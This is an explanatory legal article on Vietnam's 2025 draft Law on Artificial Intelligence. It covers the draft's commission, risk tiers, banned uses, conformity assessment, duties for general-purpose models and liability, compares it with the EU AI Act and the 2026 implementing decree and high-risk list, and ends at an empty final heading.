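# Vietnam's 2025 draft Law on Artificial Intelligence

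## What was the draft AI law, and who would have run it?

Vietnam's draft Law on Artificial Intelligence was a bill that the Ministry of Science and Technology (the Ministry) published for comment on 29 September 2025. The bill combined regulation with industrial policy. It set duties for those who build, sell or use AI systems, with heavier duties for systems that could do more harm. It also aimed to build up the technology at home through a national commission, a state fund, a shared computing network and help for small firms. On 10 December 2025 the National Assembly (Quốc hội), Vietnam's parliament, passed a much shorter law. Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), Law No. 134/2025/QH15, has 35 articles and has been in force since 1 March 2026.

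In Vietnam, the Communist Party's leadership sets policy direction through resolutions. A ministry then writes the bill, and the Government (the cabinet under the Prime Minister) submits it to the National Assembly. As Vietnamese statutes often do, this bill left much of the working detail to decrees, which the Government issues later without going back to the Assembly.

### Why a second law so soon

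In June 2025 the Assembly had already passed the Digital Technology Industry Law (No. 71/2025/QH15), which is mostly about promoting the country's technology businesses but has a chapter on AI. The chapter set out principles for developing and using AI, singled out high-risk and high-impact systems for closer management, and required AI products to carry identifying marks. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The AI bill would have taken effect the same day and repealed the chapter, so the chapter would never have applied.

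Part of the explanation is Resolution 57 of December 2024, in which the Party's Politburo (Bộ Chính trị) set out its plans for science, innovation and digital technology. Bộ Chính trị's *Đột phá phát triển khoa học, công nghệ, đổi mới sáng tạo* (2024) sets the goal of placing Vietnam among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030. The Politburo treated legal reform as the precondition for everything else, and told lawmakers to stop banning whatever they could not manage. It called for state-supervised trials of new technology, with relief from liability for firms whose trials caused economic loss for reasons outside their control. It also wanted venture funds, a fund for strategic industries (including AI), and public procurement that favoured the results of domestic research.

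The Politburo listed statutes to amend on science, investment, procurement, the state budget, intellectual property and tax, but did not ask for an AI law. It told the Government's party committee to work with the Assembly's to turn the resolution's policies into law, and to essentially finish within 2025. Much of the AI bill seems to respond to that instruction, with its own supervised trials, its own fund and its own preference for domestic products in procurement. A single chapter in an industry statute could hardly have covered all of this, which is probably the main reason for a separate law. The magazine VJST, in *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the bill as a framework law, flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

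Vietnam was also revising its national AI strategy. A draft of the revision from May 2025, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025), listed Resolution 57 among its legal grounds. On 15 September, the Ministry announced that Vietnam would have both an updated strategy and its first AI law by the end of the year, as the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins (2025) reported.

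### Ten weeks from publication to passage

The Ministry gave the public three weeks to comment. A client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025), puts the closing date at 20 October. The text changed during the consultation, reaching version 2.0 by 6 October and version 5.0 by 10 October. One copy of the 6 October version, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), still shows the drafters' edits, with old and new wording run together. The Ministry wrote both versions, but they bear the Assembly's name because the Assembly would enact the law. The 10 October version, Quốc hội's later *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), has seven chapters and 56 articles, and "the draft" from here on means that version.

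Businesses debated the draft in Hanoi on 15 October, at a workshop that the national chamber of commerce, VCCI (2025), organised with the Ministry and the Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment. One law firm's written comments for the event, Lexcomm Vietnam's *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), are dated 13 October, only three days after the version they address. Anyone who had started work on comments to the September version had to recheck every point.

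The Ministry of Justice vets bills before they go to the Assembly. Its appraisal, Bộ Tư pháp's *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), is dated 18 October, two days before the consultation closed and the Assembly's session opened. Late comments can't have had much effect on the appraisal, but they could still have influenced the bill that the Government formally submitted to the Assembly on 7 November with Chính phủ's *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025). The Minister of Science and Technology, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, presented that bill on 21 November, and the Assembly passed the law on 10 December.

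### Whom the draft covered

The draft law would have applied to AI activities in Vietnam and to activities elsewhere that affected users, organisations or systems in Vietnam (Articles 1 and 2). A company with no office in the country would have been covered if people there used its chatbot. A foreign provider would also have needed a legal entity or an agent in Vietnam if its system was high-risk, meaning it could do significant harm to life, health, rights or important public interests (Article 16).

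Article 1 of the draft also listed three exemptions:

- training, research, development and testing that stayed wholly in-house, affected nobody outside and had not yet led to a product on the market;
- systems solely for defence, security, intelligence or state cryptography;
- systems and models for research, training and scientific development.

On 6 October the draft exempted systems "solely" for research. By 10 October the word "solely" had been removed, which made it possible to argue that a model with both research and commercial uses was exempt. The defence exemption kept the word. Under a separate clause, if a system served both an exempt purpose and a civilian one, the law would apply to its civilian functions once they reached the market. The law would therefore have covered a face-recognition system sold to shopping centres, even if the army's use of the same system was exempt.

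Article 3 of the draft defined five roles, and a person's duties depended on their role. A developer does the research and development that creates an AI system or a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task and serve as the base for other systems. A provider puts a system or model on the market, or into use, under its own name or brand, whether or not it charges. Releasing open-source code with no commercial aim does not make someone a provider. A deployer uses an AI system in professional work or to provide a service. A user is an individual who interacts with a system. An affected person is an individual whose life, health, honour, dignity, rights or lawful interests are directly and significantly harmed or changed by a system's results.

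One firm could hold several of these roles and would then owe the duties of each. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and runs it on loan applications would be developer, provider and deployer. A loan officer who works with the system would be a user, and an applicant whom the bank turns down because of the score would be an affected person, who may never have known that the system existed.

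The 6 October version also defined the roles of importer and distributor. The draft no longer defined either, but its Article 11 still required "the provider or importer" to classify a system by risk before sale. The reference to importers looks like a leftover from fast editing, and it would have mattered to any local company reselling foreign software.

### The commission and its standing body

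Article 7 of the draft would have created a National Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Prime Minister. Its members would have been leaders of the ministries responsible for technology, the economy, security, defence, culture and education, and an "appropriate proportion" of experts, scientists and business people. The earlier version of 6 October would have reserved at least 30% of the seats for members from outside the state.

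Most of the commission's powers were about coordination. It could decide important questions of AI policy and strategy, press ministries and provinces to carry out their tasks, advise on major national AI projects, propose changes in the law, and lead the review of the risk criteria. It would also settle disputes between ministries over jurisdiction. It had to report every year to the Prime Minister, who would also chair it.

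Under Article 22 of the draft, the commission could have designated a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk, the draft's term for large-scale risk arising from the most capable models. The provider would then have faced extra duties. This was the only power of the commission that came close to a regulator's decision about a particular product. It would not have certified, inspected or fined anyone.

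That work would have gone largely to the Ministry, which Article 7 of the draft made the commission's standing body. A provider unsure how to classify its system could have sent the technical file to the Ministry, whose written answer would have had legal force (Article 11 of the draft). Under Article 52 of the draft, the Ministry would also have issued technical standards, organised the testing and certification of high-risk systems, led specialised inspections and dealt with violations in its field. The same article made it responsible for developing the national AI industry. Vietnam's shortage of AI specialists is a reason to keep them in one place, but the Ministry would often have had to decide whether a domestic AI product was safe enough to sell while also wanting it to succeed.

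### One portal, one register

Companies would have dealt with this system mainly through a one-stop AI portal. Under Article 8 of the draft, the Ministry would have run the portal as part of the national public-service portal. Companies would have used it to ask about risk classification, register AI systems, file for conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements), apply for supervised trials, report incidents and pay fees. They could also have filed one combined impact report there instead of separate reports under the AI, personal data and data laws.

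Files would be submitted through the Ministry's single portal, but Article 8 of the draft left each decision with the ministry or province that already had authority over the field. The Ministry would route the files, follow up on deadlines and publish progress. An application for a hospital's diagnostic system could therefore go through the portal and still wait for a decision from the health authorities.

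To deal with slow offices, the draft included an option that Vietnamese officials call "silence is consent", under which an application counts as approved if the authority does not answer by the deadline. The draft did not apply this rule to any procedure itself, but left the Government to set the criteria and conditions for each group of procedures. The idea is attractive for routine registrations, but if it were applied to certificates for high-risk medical systems, a system could be approved without a safety check because the authority missed a deadline. Nothing in Article 8 of the draft ruled that out.

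The Ministry would also have run the national database of AI systems behind the portal (Article 23 of the draft). Providers would have had to register high-risk systems there before putting them on the market or into use, and basic information about those systems would have been public, except where it involved state secrets, trade secrets or personal data. Registration would have been voluntary for other permitted systems. Article 27 provided for a second database with a similar name, which would have held data for training AI, including priority datasets in areas such as health, education, agriculture, and Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages.

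### Money, computing and the security ministries

Article 34 of the draft would have set up a National AI Development Fund, a non-profit state fund outside the regular budget. The state would have supplied its founding capital, and domestic and foreign donors could have contributed. The fund could have paid for research on core technology and on large language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, taken stakes in start-ups, and helped to build computing capacity, train specialists and bring AI into small firms. The draft required the fund to keep grants separate from venture investments because they carry different risks, and allowed it to invest through licensed intermediaries. The draft did not specify the fund's size.

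Article 26 of the draft described a national computing network with three parts. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Ministry of Defence would have managed the part that served state administration, defence, security and critical national information systems. The Ministry would have coordinated the part for science and innovation, linking universities and research institutes. Private and state companies would have built the third part and could have chosen whether to connect it to the network. A company that joined would have had to meet security and connection standards, publish its services and prices, accept inspection and treat customers equally. The Government would have set the rules for allocating computing power, including how to redirect it in an emergency.

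The Ministry of Public Security would have done much more than guard this equipment. Under Article 52 of the draft, it would have run its own AI laboratories and innovation centres, led the design of access controls and technical identification in AI systems for administration, security and defence, and investigated crimes that exploit AI. It would therefore have built and operated AI on a large scale while also helping to police its misuse. Because the draft exempted systems used solely for security, this overlap mattered most in ordinary administration. The Ministry of Defence would have dealt only with military AI, the defence industry and the protection of national interests in cyberspace. Other ministries would have written guidance for their own sectors, and provincial People's Committees, the local governments, would have handled inspections and complaints in their areas.

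The draft did not fully settle who would be responsible for what. Article 26 gave the state part of the network to Public Security and Defence together, while Article 52 gave the lead to Public Security alone. Article 26 also left investment in computing for the economy to companies, but Article 52 had the Ministry running infrastructure for "economic development". The commission would soon have needed its power to settle such overlaps.

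### What the decrees would decide

Many of the draft's 56 articles name a subject but leave the details to be decided elsewhere. The main decisions would have been divided as follows.

| Question | Who would settle it | Article of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure a system's level of risk | Government | 9, 51 |
| Which systems are high-risk, and which of them need an outside check | Prime Minister | 15, 51 |
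| The technical threshold for systemic risk in a general-purpose model | Government | 22 |
| Which procedures run on "silence is consent" | Government | 8 |
| How to apply for a supervised trial, and who qualifies | The Ministry | 33 |
| How the commission and the fund are organised | Government | 51 |
| Penalties and minimum insurance cover | Government | 46, 51 |
| Which agency leads on each task of state management | Government | 50, 51 |

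A company reading the draft in October 2025 could work out its role and its general duties. It could not check whether its product was on the high-risk list, because the list did not exist yet, and it could not tell how large a fine it risked. A reasonable argument for leaving these details to decrees is that a decree is much quicker to change than a statute, and a list of dangerous AI uses soon goes out of date. The drawback is that the executive would mostly have determined the law's burden on business and its protection for the public after the Assembly had approved the framework.

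The draft left some matters open because it was unfinished. Articles 4 and 51 gave the Government the task of issuing the national AI ethics framework, while Article 41 gave it to the Prime Minister. Article 55 had a note in square brackets reminding the drafters to list the amendments to other statutes, in place of the amendments themselves.

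## How did the draft sort AI systems by risk?

Under the draft, a company's duties depended on its role and on the risk of its AI system. The National Assembly's 10 October text sorted systems into four risk tiers. The arrangement closely resembles the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which bans a few uses of AI and requires checks on dangerous ones and openness about some others. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, describes even the shorter enacted law as taking many of its concepts from the EU.

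### The four tiers

Article 10 of the draft set a test for each tier:

- Unacceptable risk: a system that could do serious and irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order and safety, or that someone uses for acts the law prohibits.
- High risk: a system that could do significant harm to the life, health, rights or lawful interests of people or organisations, or to other important public interests.
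- Medium risk: a system outside the top two tiers that could deceive, confuse or manipulate users because they do not realise that they are dealing with AI or with content made by AI. Cases where this is obvious from the context did not count.
- Low risk: everything else.

The draft defined the medium tier by deception and the tiers above it by the size of the harm, so a system that could do minor damage but deceived nobody would have been low-risk.

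The draft distinguished harms that would get a system banned from those that would get it checked only by calling the first "serious and irreparable" and the second "significant". Article 9 gave some guidance by requiring classification to rest on scientific evidence and verifiable data. Classification also had to take account of a system's autonomy, ability to learn, intended purpose and likely consequences, and how widely its effects would spread. The same face-recognition software could thus be low-risk when sorting holiday photos but high-risk when deciding who may collect a pension.

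### The six named bans

Article 14 of the draft would have banned anyone from putting an unacceptable-risk system on the market or into use. The ban covered any system for carrying out acts that the law already prohibits, plus six named cases. Four of the six closely resemble prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU act.

| Banned by Article 14 of the draft | Position in the EU act |
|---|---|
| Deliberately manipulating people so that they lose their autonomy and suffer physical or mental harm | Similar ban, which can also cover financial harm |
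| Social scoring by state bodies, organisations or companies that leads to adverse or unfair treatment in unrelated areas of life | Similar ban, which also covers treatment out of proportion to the person's conduct |
| Exploiting weaknesses linked to age, disability or economic and social circumstances to influence behaviour in harmful ways | Similar ban |
| Building or using large face-recognition databases from images gathered indiscriminately and unlawfully from the internet or surveillance cameras | Bans building such databases by indiscriminate scraping, with no need to show that the scraping broke another law |
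| Producing or spreading AI-made fake content that could seriously endanger public order, safety or national security | No equivalent ban, but a duty to disclose deepfakes |
| Developing or using AI to oppose the Vietnamese state | No equivalent |

The word "unlawfully" weakened the ban on face databases, because an authority would first have had to show that a company broke another rule, such as one on personal data, when it collected the pictures.

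The last two bans are Vietnam's own. The draft would have banned developing or using AI systems to oppose the state, but it did not define what counted as opposing the state. Because the ban required that purpose, the maker of a general chatbot could have argued that only a user who used it against the state broke the rule. A foreign company would still have risked the authorities interpreting the clause differently.

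The draft also left out several bans in the EU act. That act prohibits using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, reading people's emotions at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons), and inferring race or religion from biometric data. It also restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Several of these rules limit what the state can do, and the draft's bans included nothing similar.

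It was also unclear whether Article 14 of the draft listed every kind of unacceptable-risk system. Under its wording, these systems "include" the named cases, so a system might have met the general test in Article 10 without being on the list. The bans were to start in January 2027, 12 months after the law took effect, which would have given companies some time to find out whether their systems were covered.

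### From classification to sale

Before sale or deployment, the provider or importer had to assess the system, choose its risk tier, keep a technical file and take legal responsibility for the result (Article 11 of the draft). This applied to every system, including low-risk ones.

A provider unsure how to classify its system could ask the Ministry for a binding written answer, and could complain or sue if it disagreed with that answer. This is valuable protection for a business trying in good faith to apply a vague test. But Article 11 of the draft set no deadline for the answer and gave the option only to providers, although importers had the same duty to classify.

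A medium-risk system could then go on sale once it met the rules on transparency and labelling. A high-risk system needed a conformity assessment first, covering the general requirements for such systems and any standards for its sector. Articles 15 and 18 of the draft provided two routes:

1. An outside body that the state had designated or recognised would assess the system and issue a certificate.
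2. The provider would assess the system itself, sign a declaration of conformity and answer in law for its accuracy.

The draft called the second route "supervision during use", which is misleading because the provider still had to finish the assessment before sale, with state inspection afterwards. Under either route, the provider also had to register the system and keep it up to standard while it was on the market. Authorities could suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system no longer met the requirements.

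The EU act also uses both self-assessment and outside assessment. It lets providers assess most of the high-risk uses it lists, and requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need it. Vietnam's draft let the Prime Minister decide which systems would need which kind of assessment.

### Changes, foreign certificates and trials

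AI systems often change after sale, so a risk assessment can become outdated. The draft required a new one after a "significant change", which Article 3 defined as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed or declared purpose. The EU act defines "substantial modification" in nearly the same words.

A bank that retrains its lending model every month on new repayment data would not have needed a new assessment if the original file described and assessed the retraining, but it would have needed one if it began using the model to price insurance. The rule is sensible, since nobody could certify a learning system again every month, but it also gave providers a reason to describe future updates as broadly as an assessor would accept.

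Under Article 24 of the draft, a foreign certificate would have counted only if a Vietnamese authority recognised it and the protection behind it was at least equal to Vietnam's. The authority could have based recognition on a treaty or mutual recognition agreement, an approved foreign assessment body, compatible standards, or an arrangement for joint supervision. The Government would have published a list of the countries and organisations it accepted.

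Recognition of a foreign certificate could shorten the Vietnamese procedure or replace part of it. The authority could still order more tests if it doubted the certificate or if conditions in Vietnam were different. For example, a speech system that had passed tests in English might need new ones for Vietnamese regional accents.

A company with a novel product could also apply for controlled testing, a trial in real conditions with limits on time, scale and participants. Article 33 of the draft allowed up to 24 months from approval, plus one extension of up to 12 months in special cases, so the product might be obsolete before a full three-year trial ended.

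If the authority confirmed the trial results, the company could use a shortened assessment procedure. It could reuse the trial data in its file and would not have to repeat tests that were still valid (Article 37 of the draft). A trial could not replace the certificate, though Article 18 listed trials among the ways to obtain certification and then ruled that out in the same sentence. The definition in Article 3 mentioned relief from some legal conditions, but Article 33 did not name any that the authority could waive.

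### Three systems and a missing list

A bank might use software that approves or refuses loans with no human involved. A wrong refusal can make someone lose a home or a business, and a biased system can repeat the mistake thousands of times. The software would very likely have met the test of significant harm to people's lawful interests, and in October 2025 the bank could have worked that out itself.

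The bank could not have known what to do next, because the Prime Minister had not yet written the list that would assign each high-risk system to one of the two routes. The draft also described this list inconsistently, as covering high-risk systems under both routes in Article 15 but only those that needed an assessment before sale in Article 51. If the list had left out lending, the bank would not have known whether its software was still high-risk under the general test in Article 10.

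A shop's customer-service chatbot would probably have been medium-risk, because customers might take it for a person. But the tier excluded systems whose nature was obvious from the context, so a shop could have argued that a clear label made its chatbot low-risk and therefore exempt from the duty to inform users. The better reading is that a provider should classify the chatbot as it would appear without the label.

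A spam filter would have been low-risk. It can hide an important email, but it rarely does significant harm and does not pose as a person. Its provider would still have had to classify it and keep a technical file.

### How Decree 142 and Decision 33 filled the gap

The enacted law has only three tiers (high, medium and low) and again leaves the list to the Prime Minister. The Government set out the working rules in Decree 142/2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI* dates the consultation on the decree to 9 February 2026, its signing to 30 April and its entry into force to 1 May. Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed Decision 33/2026, which contains the list, on 30 June. It took effect on 15 August, five and a half months after the law.

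Decree 142 settled how the Prime Minister's list is used. Under Article 6, as Nam Dương explains in *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a system is high-risk if it is on the list. The people who write the list now use the general test of harm as a guide, and a provider only has to check whether its system is there. This is much easier for companies, but a dangerous system in an unlisted field escapes the high-risk duties until the Prime Minister adds it.

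Decision 33 selects systems using the criteria in Article 8(1) of Decree 142 and leaves out those that Article 8(2) excludes, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026). Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* groups the criteria under three heads:

- impact, including the possible damage, the degree of automation and people's ability to supervise the system and step in;
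- field of use, especially essential sectors and those that directly concern the public interest;
- scale, meaning the number of people affected or the system's links to critical infrastructure.

Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) describes the exclusions for the high and medium tiers together. They can cover internal systems, office tools, technical editing, some back-end processing, and AI in art, games and film. A bank's lending software is in a sense an internal system, but it is on the list, so the exclusion for internal use must be narrower than it sounds.

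Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 systems in Decision 33:

| Field | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Autonomous driving, air traffic management, protection of critical infrastructure |
| Ethnic and religious affairs | 7 | Deciding applications without an official's review |
| Education | 3 | Automatic exams and ranking, biometric monitoring of learners, self-study content from uncontrolled data |
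| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical robots |
| Banking | 2 | High-value transactions and loan decisions without human approval |
| Court proceedings | 1 | Large-scale biometric systems in public-interest civil cases |

Transport has 31 entries, two-thirds of the list, partly because the field seems to be divided more finely than the others. Collision avoidance and emergency flight decisions are listed separately, while a single banking entry covers automatic lending. The transport category is also broad, and Việt Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) includes in it systems with access to the monitoring of urban water supply and lighting. The number of entries therefore doesn't show how much of the danger is in transport.

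The bank's software is high-risk if it scores applicants and decides on loans without independent approval by a credit officer. Decision 33 also assigns each system an assessment route, as Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains. The firm notes that many systems are on the list only if nobody meaningfully reviews their output. A bank could therefore avoid the high-risk duties by having an officer approve each decision, though that will depend largely on whether an officer who accepts nearly every recommendation counts as independent. This would not work under the EU act, which treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk even when a human makes the final decision.

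The draft would have made registration voluntary for a medium-risk system like the chatbot, but Decree 142 requires its provider to prepare a classification file and notify the Ministry before use. The burden should be modest, since the notification is a self-declaration and automatically produces an identification code. The spam filter remains low-risk and needs no notification.

Decision 33's high-risk list omits recruitment, although the EU act includes it and accounts of the first consultation text, from September 2025, listed it among the high-risk sectors. Software that rejects job applicants without a human reading their applications is therefore outside the high-risk tier. So is software that reads medical scans, because both healthcare entries concern surgery, although the rules on medical equipment may still apply.

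The EU act has no separate field for ethnic and religious affairs. The draft's entries in this field include systems that suspend benefits on suspicion of fraud and systems that classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. Placing these systems in the high-risk tier subjects them to checks but also implies that officials may use them.

Controlled testing also remained. Viet An Law describes three levels of trial under Decree 142. Provinces or ministries confirm trials at the first two levels, depending on the trial's location, and the Ministry of Public Security confirms those at the third. Applicants need liability insurance or an equivalent guarantee if their system directly threatens life or health, or could cause large-scale property damage.

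The high-risk duties will also apply to companies sooner than they would have under the draft. Articles 54 and 56 of the draft would have brought the duties fully into force in July 2027 and given existing systems another 24 months, probably until mid-2029. Under Decision 33, most listed systems already in operation must comply by 1 March 2027, and those in healthcare, education and finance by 1 September 2027.

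## What did the draft require of developers, providers and deployers, and who would pay for harm?

The draft placed most duties on providers, and deployers shared many of them for high-risk systems. The developer of an ordinary system sold by someone else had few duties unless the system failed. The National Assembly's 10 October text divided the main duties for a high-risk system as follows.

| Duty | Who owed it | Article of the draft |
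|---|---|---|
| Classify the system and keep a technical file | Provider or importer | 11 |
| Complete a conformity assessment before sale | Provider | 15, 18 |
| Manage risk, check data, keep people in control, register the system and monitor it after release | Provider and deployer | 16 |
| Build in automatic logs | Provider | 17 |
| Answer for the system's accuracy, transparency and safety | Provider and deployer | 12 |
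| Repair, suspend or withdraw a faulty system | Developer and provider | 13 |
| Record faults and report them to the provider | Deployer and user | 13 |
| Hold insurance or equivalent security | Provider and deployer | 46 |

### One list for two companies

Article 16 of the draft gave providers and deployers the same duties. They had to manage the system's risks throughout its life, reduce bias, and make sure that the data used to train, test and run it came from a known source, were of good quality and represented the people concerned. Their duties also covered accuracy, cybersecurity, an up-to-date technical file, feedback from users after release, and reports to the authorities about significant changes. They had to follow the national AI ethics framework, which was voluntary for most others.

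A single list of duties is a problem because providers and deployers control different things. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can check the scans it feeds in, but it usually has no access to the images the maker used for training. In its client note on the first published version, Baker McKenzie (2025) expected responsibilities to depend on each company's actual role and control, with the Government working out the details. That reading is sensible, but Article 16 did not say this. The enacted law gives providers and deployers separate lists (Article 14).

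Article 16's duty of human control required that people be able to supervise a high-risk system and step in, but they had to make the final decision only where a sector's own law required it. Article 16 alone would not have stopped a private company from letting such a system decide by itself.

Article 17 of the draft required the provider to build in logs that automatically recorded the system's operation. After an incident or in a dispute, authorities and courts could demand these logs from the provider or the deployer. The draft set no minimum period for keeping them. An older wording, visible in the National Assembly's marked-up copy of 6 October, required at least three years and listed what a log should contain: the inputs, the intermediate steps where feasible, the output with its level of confidence, and any human intervention. Unless a decree restored a minimum period, a person who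 discovered the harm late might have found that the company had already deleted the logs.

The draft required a foreign provider's legal entity or agent in Vietnam to handle notification, registration and testing for the provider's high-risk systems, and to take responsibility for violations. Few local firms would accept that responsibility for a low fee when they did not make the product.

### Notices, labels and faults

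The main duty for medium-risk systems was transparency. Under Article 12, the provider had to design the system so that the deployer could clearly tell users they were dealing with AI, and the system had to keep a technical record that the notice appeared. Under Article 19, the deployer had to follow the transparency and labelling rules when using the system. High-risk systems needed the same notices.

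Article 12 required text, images, sound and video that AI had made or substantially changed to carry a label that both people and machines could read, once someone published the material widely. It did not specify who had to attach this label, but it required the provider to mark realistic imitations of people, objects, places or events and make their origin traceable. If the provider and deployer did not take reasonable technical measures, and the content misled people or violated someone's rights, they were jointly liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from either. The draft made no allowance for film or art, while the enacted law lets such works carry the label in a way that does not interfere with the audience's experience.

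Article 19 also required a foreign company with a medium-risk system to appoint a legal representative or contact point in Vietnam. The 6 October version had no such rule for medium-risk systems. Most chatbots and image generators would probably have been medium-risk, so a small foreign developer with a few hundred paying users in Vietnam would have needed a representative or contact point there.

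Article 13 of the draft imposed incident duties for systems in every risk tier. If a system had a technical fault, gave wrong results or behaved unexpectedly, its developer and provider had to urgently repair, suspend or withdraw it and notify the authorities. Deployers and users had to record the problem, tell the provider and help to fix it. The authorities could order the system to be suspended, withdrawn or reassessed.

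The draft's trigger for notifying the state was much too broad. Article 3 defined a "serious incident" as one that caused or could cause consequences such as death, grave injury, major damage or the disruption of essential services, but Article 13 did not use the term. Read literally, Article 13 would have required a provider to notify the state if its chatbot gave the wrong opening hours for a shop. The enacted law requires notification only for serious incidents.

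Article 13 also barred deployers and users from intervening in a faulty system or modifying it without permission, although Article 16 required deployers of high-risk systems to be able to intervene. The rules are compatible if switching a system off counts as control and rewriting it counts as interference, but users, such as a nurse with a malfunctioning infusion pump, should not have to work out that distinction themselves.

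### Explanations, and limits on public bodies

Under Article 12 of the draft, a person affected by a high-risk system's decision could ask for a reasonable explanation of how the system reached it, including the source of the data, the method of processing and the grounds for the result. The explanation had to be given within a "reasonable" time and could not reveal state secrets, trade secrets or personal data. A bank could presumably have told an applicant that two late payments had lowered her score without giving her the formula. But a company could have used the trade secrets exception to say very little, and the draft did not name the body that would decide whether an explanation was good enough.

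Article 12 also did not give the person a right to have a human review the decision. Article 42 came closer for public bodies by barring them from using AI to make fully automated decisions that might directly affect someone's rights, duties or lawful interests, unless a sectoral law allowed it. The competent official bore final responsibility. Public bodies also had to disclose what they used AI for and set up a way to handle complaints.

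Article 43 of the draft required public bodies to assess an AI system's likely effects on rights, privacy, fairness and access to services before using it. The assessment had to cover bias, leaks of personal data, vulnerable groups, human intervention and the procedure for errors. The public body then had to publish all or part of the report, leaving out state secrets. Article 43 applied to any AI used in administration or public services, but Article 42 required an assessment only for high-risk systems and others that could significantly affect rights, fairness or privacy. This left unclear whether a public body had to assess a low-risk system, such as a spam filter on its public inbox.

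The 6 October version had required impact assessments from private companies too, if they developed or deployed high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk. The version from four days later required them only from public bodies. A private hospital or bank would still have had to manage risk under Article 16, but it would not have had to publish anything about the system's effect on people's rights.

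### General-purpose models

Many companies build their products on a model that another company trained, so the draft set duties for both. Under Article 20, those who develop or supply a general-purpose model had to:

- assess its risks and publish basic information about its abilities, suitable uses, known risks and safeguards;
- keep a technical file, protect data and follow the national ethics framework;
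- give customers the technical information and tools they need to meet their own duties;
- monitor and repair the model, and keep it under human control;
- make its output identifiable as AI content.

The draft exempted open-source models from the duties to publish risk information and to supply customers with documents and tools, unless the models carried systemic risk. The exemption also ended for a company that used an open-source model to offer a high-risk system under its own brand (Article 21 of the draft). That company would have had to produce the missing information itself.

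Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* (2025) traces these rules largely to EU concepts. It lists compliance with intellectual property law among the basic duties in the first published version. The 6 October version still required a policy on such compliance. Unlike the EU act, which requires model providers to have a copyright policy, the draft placed no such duty on them and left the matter to existing intellectual property law.

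Under Article 21, a company using someone else's model had to assess the risks of its own system and could not cite the model to escape or reduce its liability. It could reuse the model supplier's documents if it verified them. The rule protects customers, because companies could otherwise blame each other. But it is hard on small Vietnamese firms, which cannot inspect or change a foreign model and have little power to negotiate the supplier's terms.

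The heavier duties applied to models with systemic risk. Article 22 of the draft gave three ways for a model to fall into this group:

1. It had high-impact capabilities and significantly affected many systems, sectors or users.
2. Its size, computing power or range of uses passed a technical threshold that the Government would set.
3. The national AI commission designated it on qualitative criteria.

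The EU act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Vietnam's draft had not yet set a threshold, and its test of high impact would have applied even without one. The draft required providers to notify the authorities before releasing a model that met the test or passed the threshold, but allowed them to present technical arguments that the model posed no systemic risk. Article 22 did not give them a similar chance to respond before the commission designated a model.

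Providers of these models had to evaluate them with standardised methods and conduct adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model misbehave. They also had to manage systemic risks continuously, report serious incidents, and secure the models, their algorithms and their data.

If a provider failed in these duties, or the model caused serious consequences, the authorities could withdraw the model or ban it from the Vietnamese market. They could also order repairs or a suspension earlier if they had reasonable evidence of a danger of serious harm. These powers would have been strong over a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can cut off access, but much weaker over an open model, because people who have already downloaded a copy can keep using it.

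### Was the liability really strict?

Article 46 of the draft made providers and deployers of high-risk systems liable for harm without proof of fault (strict liability). They could avoid liability by proving that they had fully applied the risk-management measures in Chapter II, which contained the duties described above. The same clause treated the harm as damage from a "source of extreme danger" under the Civil Code.

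Article 601 of the Civil Code covers things like motor vehicles, power lines, working factories, explosives and dangerous animals. According to LawNet's *Regulations on Compensation for damage caused by sources of extreme danger*, whoever is responsible for such a thing must pay for the damage it causes even if they are not at fault. The exceptions are harm that the victim caused entirely and intentionally, and harm from force majeure or an emergency. There is no exception for following the rules, so a factory that meets every safety standard must still pay if it poisons a neighbour's well.

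Liability is not strict if full compliance is a defence. Article 46 referred to the Civil Code's rule but allowed this defence, which the rule does not contain. The defence would probably have survived in court, because Article 6 of the draft gave the AI law priority over other laws on the same matter. The result would have been closer to presumed fault, where the company has to prove that it behaved properly. VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings* describes another version of the bill in which only the civil-law exemptions applied, which would have been strict liability in the ordinary sense.

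Presumed fault still helps the victim greatly, because the company has the files and the engineers. The word "fully" could also have made the defence hard to prove. A provider might have a valid certificate and still be unable to show that it had monitored the system continuously or done enough about bias. Much would have depended on how courts treated small lapses unrelated to the harm.

### Proof, shared liability and insurance

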